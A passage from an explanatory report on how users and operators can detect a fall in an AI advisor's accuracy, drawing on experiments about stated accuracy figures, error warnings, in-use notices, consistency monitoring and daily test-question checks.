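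How often a user accepts advice affects how many errors they can see. In Biswas and colleagues' data, participants changed their reports almost as often after using the AI's answer (30%) as after rejecting it (33%), but in both cases they learned whether the AI had been right. The chess experiment would be a better test because participants received a grade only for the move they played. People who had followed most suggestions in the first 20 puzzles should have lowered their rating of the AI sooner than those who had rejected most of them. The comparison would need to account for trust, since people who follow more advice probably also trust it more.

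Users who learn in the same way can appear to learn differently because they see different evidence. Suppose two users share the same standard of evidence, but one learns the outcomes of all 20 cases and the other of only ten. Under the rules in the table, the first misses the decline 24% of the time with a threshold of five errors, and the second misses it 38% of the time with a threshold of three. Attention has the same effect, since users can't learn from errors they don't see. People who watched the robot longer judged its changes more accurately, but careful people may both watch longer and judge better, so watching longer might not have helped the others.

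Researchers still lack an experiment that measures these characteristics in advance, compares users who all face the same decline with a control group that faces none, and defines beforehand who counts as having noticed it. So far, the evidence for these predictors comes mostly from people who were learning about an AI whose accuracy was constant.

### Noticing without acting

A user may know that an advisor has declined and still follow it. Suppose that after a decline, 40 of 100 users lower both their rating and their reliance, 20 lower only their rating, and 40 change neither. Then 60 users count as detectors if we measure ratings, but only 40 if we measure behaviour. The 20 who lower only their rating already know that the advisor has become worse, so they need different help from the 40 who noticed nothing.

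Biswas and colleagues separate these failures in a similar way. After feedback, a person's reported belief may not change, may change too little, or may change while their reliance stays the same. An average learning rate can't distinguish people who don't update from people who update too little, and no measure of belief alone can show whether reliance changed.

Self-confidence may explain why some people fail to act. *Human designers’ dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the project that includes the chess experiment, reports that the AI's poor performance lowered chess players' self-confidence, and that this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject suggestions. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites the same research as a sign that self-confidence may affect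 reliance more than confidence in the AI does.

This could happen because participants in the experiment who followed a bad suggestion learned only that "this move was disadvantageous." They could blame the AI for suggesting the move or themselves for playing it. Someone who blamed the AI would count the error toward a decline and lower their opinion of it. Someone who blamed themselves would not, and might feel more in need of help and accept the next suggestion too.

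In the project's other experiment, participants designed a truss, a framework of bars, to be as strong as possible for its weight. Their confidence in the AI changed when it performed poorly but not when it performed well. When the AI's accuracy changed without notice, their self-confidence fell whether the AI had become better or worse. According to the summary, people often draw the wrong lessons from feedback about both the AI and themselves. A user's growing self-doubt is therefore a poor sign that they have detected a decline, because an improvement may also cause it.

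It can also be reasonable to keep following an advisor whose accuracy has declined. In the chess example, the AI's suggestions were good 20% of the time and unaided moves were good 24% of the time, so a player who stopped following the AI would gain about one good move in 25 puzzles. That gain is too small to notice in ten puzzles and hardly worth the effort of finding a move alone. In the first conversation experiment, the students who often took advice from an assistant they rated as unreliable may have reasoned similarly about questions they were unsure of.

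In the opposite pattern, someone's rating stays the same but they start to reject more advice, both right and wrong. They have probably become warier without reporting it. Researchers can tell these people from those who missed the decline only if they collect ratings and decisions from the same people, as the chess experiment did.

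## What helps users notice a decline

Making users warier doesn't by itself help them notice a decline, and it can make their final answers less accurate. The user in the first section's table adopts 40% of the correct advice that contradicts them and 20% of the wrong advice. Suppose a warning lowers those rates to 25% and 10%. The share of final answers the user gets right then drops from 82.5% to about 80% while the advisor is 90% accurate, and from 77.5% to about 77% after the advisor's accuracy has declined to 70%. With the same ability to tell good advice from bad, this user would do best to accept nearly all advice before the decline and about as much as they did without the warning after it, which requires knowing when the decline has happened.

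A full test of a remedy would need four groups, with and without the remedy and with and without a decline in the advisor's accuracy. If the remedy helps people detect change, more of them should report a decline when accuracy has fallen, without a similar rise in false alarms when it hasn't. Most experiments on remedies keep the advisor's accuracy fixed, so they can show that people became more cautious or better informed, but they can't directly show that people would notice a change.

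### Telling users how accurate the advisor is

The simplest way to help users notice a decline is to tell them the advisor's accuracy. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claim to be the same person. Participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth in each. They then saw an AI's guesses and could switch to them. The researchers had selected these guesses from GPT-4's output so that one, two or three of the five were right. Three of the six groups also learned how many were right. The table shows the share of all transcripts on which participants switched.

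| Advisor's accuracy | Participants' own accuracy | Switched, accuracy not stated | Switched, accuracy stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 28% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 41% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 37% | 25% | 23% |

Participants who didn't know the advisors' accuracy relied on all three about equally and expected each to be right about 60% of the time, which was true only of the best one. Telling participants each advisor's accuracy significantly reduced their reliance on the two weaker advisors and made no significant difference for the best. Participants who used the advisor that was right 20% of the time without knowing its accuracy ended up significantly less accurate than they had been alone, while those who knew its accuracy did not.

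Even so, some participants kept taking advice that was worse than guessing. Participants who knew that the advisor picked the right contestant out of three only 20% of the time still switched to its answer about two thirds as often as those who didn't know.

The stated figure also had the advantage of applying to the same transcripts participants were judging. No supplier can offer this, because a supplier's figure comes from earlier cases and applies to today's advice only if nothing has changed.

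*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found a much weaker effect. The researchers showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces and asked for the probability that each person was over 21. After each estimate, participants saw an AI's prediction of whether the person was more likely over or under 21 and could revise their answer. The AI was right 76% of the time. About half of the participants learned this from the instructions, and each prediction they saw also came with the AI's success rates for people over and under 21.

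At the end, these participants' estimates of the AI's accuracy were off by 13.8 percentage points on average, compared with 18.4 points for the others. But the average estimate was nearly the same in both groups (68% and 67%), and both groups revised their answers in much the same way. The accuracy of their final answers did not differ significantly.

These results can be reconciled because a stated accuracy figure can change average reliance only if it differs from what people already believe. In the game-show experiment, participants expected 60% accuracy, and some learned that it was actually 20% or 40%. In the photograph experiment, participants who did not see the figure estimated the accuracy at 67%, fairly close to the true 76%.

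If a user believes an advisor is 90% accurate and reads that the figure is now 70%, the gap is 20 points. The gap was also 20 points for the 40% advisor in the game-show experiment, where stating the accuracy lowered switching from 24% to 17%. But participants there were about 60% confident in their own guesses, so they learned from the stated figure that the advisor was less accurate than they believed themselves to be. A user who is right only 60% of the time unaided would have less reason to respond to a fall to 70%.

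### Why a fixed figure misleads after a decline

A decline is harder to notice if the supplier tested its advisor once and still advertises 90% accuracy after the actual accuracy has fallen to 70%. A user who keeps a running average can start from the advertised figure and give it the weight of a certain number of earlier answers. The table shows the user's estimate after 50 graded answers at the lower accuracy, 35 of them right.

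| Weight the user gives the 90% figure | Estimate after 50 answers at 70% |
|---|---|
| 10 earlier answers | 73% |
| 100 earlier answers | 83% |
| 1,000 earlier answers | 89% |

A careful user would give an accuracy figure from a test of 1,000 cases more weight than one from a test of ten, which is sensible as long as the advisor's accuracy stays the same. After a decline, the figure from the larger test misleads this user more because they trust it more. Users who get no feedback are even worse off, since they have no evidence to compare with the figure.

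Updating the accuracy figure solves the problem only if the supplier bases it on recent cases. Suppose an advisor's accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. After 100 cases at the lower accuracy, an average over the latest 1,000 cases would still show 88%. An average over the latest 100 would show about 70% by then, but it would also have varied by about 3 points (one standard deviation) while the advisor was still 90% accurate. If the supplier stated the test date and the version tested, that would at least let users know when to stop relying on the result. It would also remind them that accuracy can change, which helped people track a changing proportion in the experiments by Forsgren and colleagues.

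### Warnings about errors

Many products carry a general warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested such warnings in three experiments with a fictitious medical task. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI labelled the first 60 samples, and participants then judged another 25 alone. The AI was wrong about all ten samples with one mix of colours and right about the other 50.

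In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two experiments, with 198 and 243 adults recruited online, some participants read that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The third experiment also included a group that worked without AI throughout. The table shows how often participants misclassified samples with the mix of colours that the AI got wrong.

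| Experiment and group | Errors with the AI | Errors later, without it | Reported noticing AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | – |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | – |
| 1, no information | 29% | 19% | – |
| 2, warning | 17% | 14% | 93% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% | 82% |
| 3, warning | 32% | 15% | 85% |
| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% | 81% |
| 3, no AI | 4% | 6% | – |

The general warning nearly halved these errors in the second experiment, but in the third it made almost no difference while participants were using the AI. Vicente and Matute also recommend stating the error rate instead of the accuracy. Their evidence is limited, because students who read "20% wrong" did not differ significantly from those who read "80% correct".

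In the second experiment, more people reported noticing errors after a warning, but this is weak evidence that the warning made them more attentive. The warning told them that AI systems make mistakes, and the researchers later asked whether they had seen any. The AI made errors in every condition, so a yes answer could never be a false alarm. Noticing that an advisor makes errors is also much easier than noticing that its errors have become more frequent.

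The first experiment included a small decline in accuracy, although the researchers did not ask about it. To avoid giving participants a bad first impression, they kept the AI's ten errors out of the first ten trials. The AI was therefore right in all of the first ten trials and in 80% of the next 50. Students without any information followed the second half of its wrong recommendations significantly more often than the first half. Those who had read about the 20% error rate stayed about equally cautious throughout.

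The warnings did not make students' estimates of the AI's error rate more accurate. The true rate was 17%, and students who had read nothing about the AI's accuracy came closest, with an average estimate of 22%. Those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%, and those who had read "80% correct" estimated 35%.

A warning may still help users keep judging for themselves. In the third experiment, after the researchers switched the AI off, participants who had used it without a warning continued to make its mistake 24% of the time, compared with 15% for those who had been warned and 6% for people who had never used it. The difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant at this stage. Users who adopt an advisor's errors will agree with it when it repeats them, and disagreement is one of the few signs of a decline that users can notice without feedback.

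Participants who accepted more of the wrong advice also rated the AI as more helpful, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.47 across the three experiments. They may have followed the advice because they found the AI helpful, or rated it highly because they hadn't noticed its errors. Either way, an operator that relies on satisfaction surveys could miss a decline, because the users who accept the most wrong advice may give the highest ratings.

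Users also can't tell from a permanent warning when an advisor's accuracy has declined, because the warning appears just as often before a decline as after one. The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiment had the same limitation.

### Incentives and feedback

Users might take more care if errors cost them money and they learned the result each time. Shaw and Nave tested both measures together in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They gave people reasoning puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tend to suggest a wrong answer at first sight. Participants could consult an AI assistant that, unknown to them, was instructed to give either correct or faulty answers.

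The three experiments in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* involved 1,372 people, who consulted an AI assistant on more than half of the puzzles. In the first, participants were 25 percentage points more accurate than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. In the third experiment, payment and feedback for each question changed overall performance, but the assistant's faulty answers still lowered accuracy.

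Despite this result, feedback can help users notice a decline. From feedback on earlier answers, users can learn how often an assistant is wrong, but not whether its next answer will be wrong. They have to solve the puzzle or check the answer to catch a particular error, but they only have to learn that errors have become more common to notice a decline. Participants in the conversation experiments by Jones and colleagues did learn this from feedback.

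Incentives may lead users to look for information about the advisor, though they provide none themselves. Suppose a bonus for correct work gets someone to check half of the advice they accept instead of a tenth. In the fourth section's example, this user would collect enough evidence of the fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% after 100 recommendations instead of 500. The bonus would help less if the user spent the extra effort only on answers that already looked doubtful, because a decline can produce errors that look sound.

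### Notices during use

A notice can avoid the weakness of a permanent warning by appearing only when the system estimates that the user's trust is too high or too low. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a chatbot that does this. After every exchange, it compares a score for how trustworthy the system currently is with a score for how much the user trusts it. If trust is too high, it shows the message "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes." If trust is too low, it shows a different message encouraging the user to rely on the system.

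Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, in 144 recorded steps. A hidden experimenter introduced flaws into some of the chatbot's answers and lowered its visible score. Participants' trust scores did not change after 16 of these 25 declines. When they did change, the direction varied. On average, trust fell among hiring experts and rose among people without financial expertise.

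The written notices had little visible effect. When the chatbot displayed only the message about excessive trust, the trust score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps. It stayed the same on 19 of the 29 steps where the two scores matched and the design called for no message. The score therefore changed no more often with the warning than without it, although there were too few steps for a firm comparison.

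Trust changed much more often when the system also instructed the language model to correct or explain its answer. It rose on 14 of 21 such steps and fell on only five. Extra explanations raised trust further on three of the four occasions when the system had judged it too high. A well-explained answer may reassure users who need to become more sceptical.

Ding and colleagues designed the study to see how the software behaves, not to measure how warnings affect users in general. It had no comparison group, and the scores are rough. The user's trust score depends mostly on whether they accept answers, so they may have noticed a change even if their score stayed the same. The system's score started at 92.5%, taken from the language model's result on a general knowledge test, and then followed the experimenter's judgement of each change. It did not measure the accuracy of the chatbot's answers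 on these tasks.

The notices were also too common to be very informative. Under the intended thresholds, the scores differed enough to warrant a notice on 103 of the 144 steps. Users who see a notice on most screens have little reason to suspect that something new has happened.

The value of a notice depends on how much more often it appears after a decline than before one. Suppose a monitor shows a notice in 80% of the periods when the advisor has declined and in 5% of the periods when it hasn't. Each notice then provides ln(80 ÷ 5), or 2.8 nats, of evidence. That is about as much evidence of a fall in accuracy from 90% to 70% as 18 graded answers provide. If the monitor instead shows a notice in 30% of the periods without a decline, each notice provides only 1.0 nat, slightly less than a single known error.

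### Monitoring without known answers

An advisor's operator sees far more of its output than any single user, but often doesn't know which answers are right either. The operator can still measure whether the advisor gives the same answer when asked again and whether its reasoning contradicts itself. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested whether such measures warn of falling accuracy.

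Şenol tested how well three language models kept track of budgets, stocks, laboratory supplies or project deadlines over 100-turn conversations. In each turn, the model received news, such as a delivery to a warehouse, and answered a question about the current state. A separate program calculated the correct answer, so Şenol could grade every turn. All three models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions did not become harder. The table shows average scores for GPT-4o-mini, the model with the most complete measurements.

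| Measure | What a high score means | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The answer is right | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | Repeated attempts give the same answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | Successive steps do not contradict each other | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | Repeated attempts use similar wording | 0.94 | 0.98 |

An operator without the correct answers would have seen the replies become slightly more similar while almost all of them were becoming wrong. Consistency rose between turns 6 and 15, as accuracy halved, and fell only later. Şenol suggests that once a model starts from the wrong stock level, it can reason from it coherently and repeatedly. The replies would look as orderly as before to a user who doesn't know the true level.

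Automatic alarms based on these measures did not solve the problem. In a further test, the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the whole conversation, which prevented the early collapse. Şenol then made the questions harder partway through some conversations. With one model, an alarm based on coherence went off in 11 of 18 of these conversations, but also in 6 of 12 in which the difficulty had not changed. With another model, the counts were 16 of 18 and 3 of 12. The second model's result is better than chance, but there were still too many false alarms for an operator to act on each one.

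The models were small or old by current standards, and a stronger one was too accurate for the benchmark's hardest settings. Current assistants may therefore lose less accuracy in long conversations. Even so, the measures would still be weak, because consistent answers can all be wrong.

The study also shows that an advisor can become less accurate without any update from its supplier. Its accuracy may depend on the length of the conversation. A user whose assistant seems to have become less accurate can start a new conversation with an up-to-date summary of the facts. In the experiment, the models that received a correct summary were still right 65% to 71% of the time after turn 20.

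### Questions with known answers

The most direct way for an operator to detect a decline is to ask the advisor questions whose answers it already knows. This produces graded answers without waiting for users to report outcomes. Şenol gives a formula for the smallest fall in accuracy that a given number of graded answers can reveal. In simpler notation, it is

smallest detectable fall = (a × σ before + b × σ after) ÷ √n

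Here n is the number of graded answers, and σ is √(p × (1 − p)) for an accuracy of p. The value of a sets the false-alarm rate, and b sets the chance of detection. With a = 1.64 and b = 0.84, a single test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% then takes about 20 graded answers, in line with the figure in the second section for a change at a known time. An operator that repeats the test every day needs a lower false-alarm rate. For one false alarm per 1,000 tests, a = 3.09 and the number of graded answers needed rises to about 43.

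One conversation rarely provides enough graded answers to detect a decline, but an operator can combine answers from many conversations. In Şenol's simulations, monitoring a single conversation reliably revealed only falls of about 50 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 80%. Combining six conversations revealed falls of 20 points, and combining 18 revealed falls of 10.

Suppose an operator asks an advisor a fresh set of test questions every day and sounds an alarm when the number of errors reaches a limit. The table shows how well this works for three test sizes, calculated with the binomial distribution.

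| Questions per day | Errors that trigger an alarm | Days between false alarms at 90% | Daily chance of an alarm at 80% | Daily chance of an alarm at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | about 420 | 9% | 39% |
| 50 | 12 | about 310 | 29% | 86% |
| 100 | 20 | about 500 | 54% | 99% |

With 100 questions a day, the operator would almost certainly detect the fall to 70% on the first day, while a user who learns one outcome in five would need more than a month. The test would detect a fall to 80% within about two days on average. CUSUM, which adds up evidence from day to day, would detect small declines sooner than a test that judges each day separately.

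The test questions have to resemble what users ask. If an advisor's accuracy falls because users bring it new kinds of cases, it will still score 90% on a test made up of old cases. The test conditions also have to match those users face. An operator that tested Şenol's models only at the start of conversations would have measured about 60% accuracy, while users 50 turns in were getting about 10%.

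Real outcomes avoid this mismatch, and an organisation can pool them. If 100 employees each learn one outcome every two working days, together they produce 50 graded answers a day, enough for the middle row of the table. One employee alone would need about 90 working days to collect the 45 graded answers that a perfect observer needs. The pooled record is reliable only if employees report correct answers as well as errors, and they may be more likely to report errors.

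Operators also have to tell users what they find. An alarm from the 100-question test is about 500 times as likely on a day when the advisor is 70% accurate as on a day when it is 90% accurate. A user who learns of one such alarm gets 6.2 nats of evidence, as much as from about 40 graded answers of their own. Operators could report that the advisor got 28 of the latest 100 test questions wrong instead of the usual 10. Unlike a general warning, this would tell users both that something had changed and how far to lower their estimate of its accuracy.

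Users whose supplier publishes nothing can run a smaller test themselves. Someone who has the correct answers to 40 past cases can put those cases to the advisor every month or whenever a new version appears. If the cases are typical, the previous section's rule, which signals a decline at eight or more errors in 40 answers, will catch most falls to 70% accuracy and raise few false alarms.
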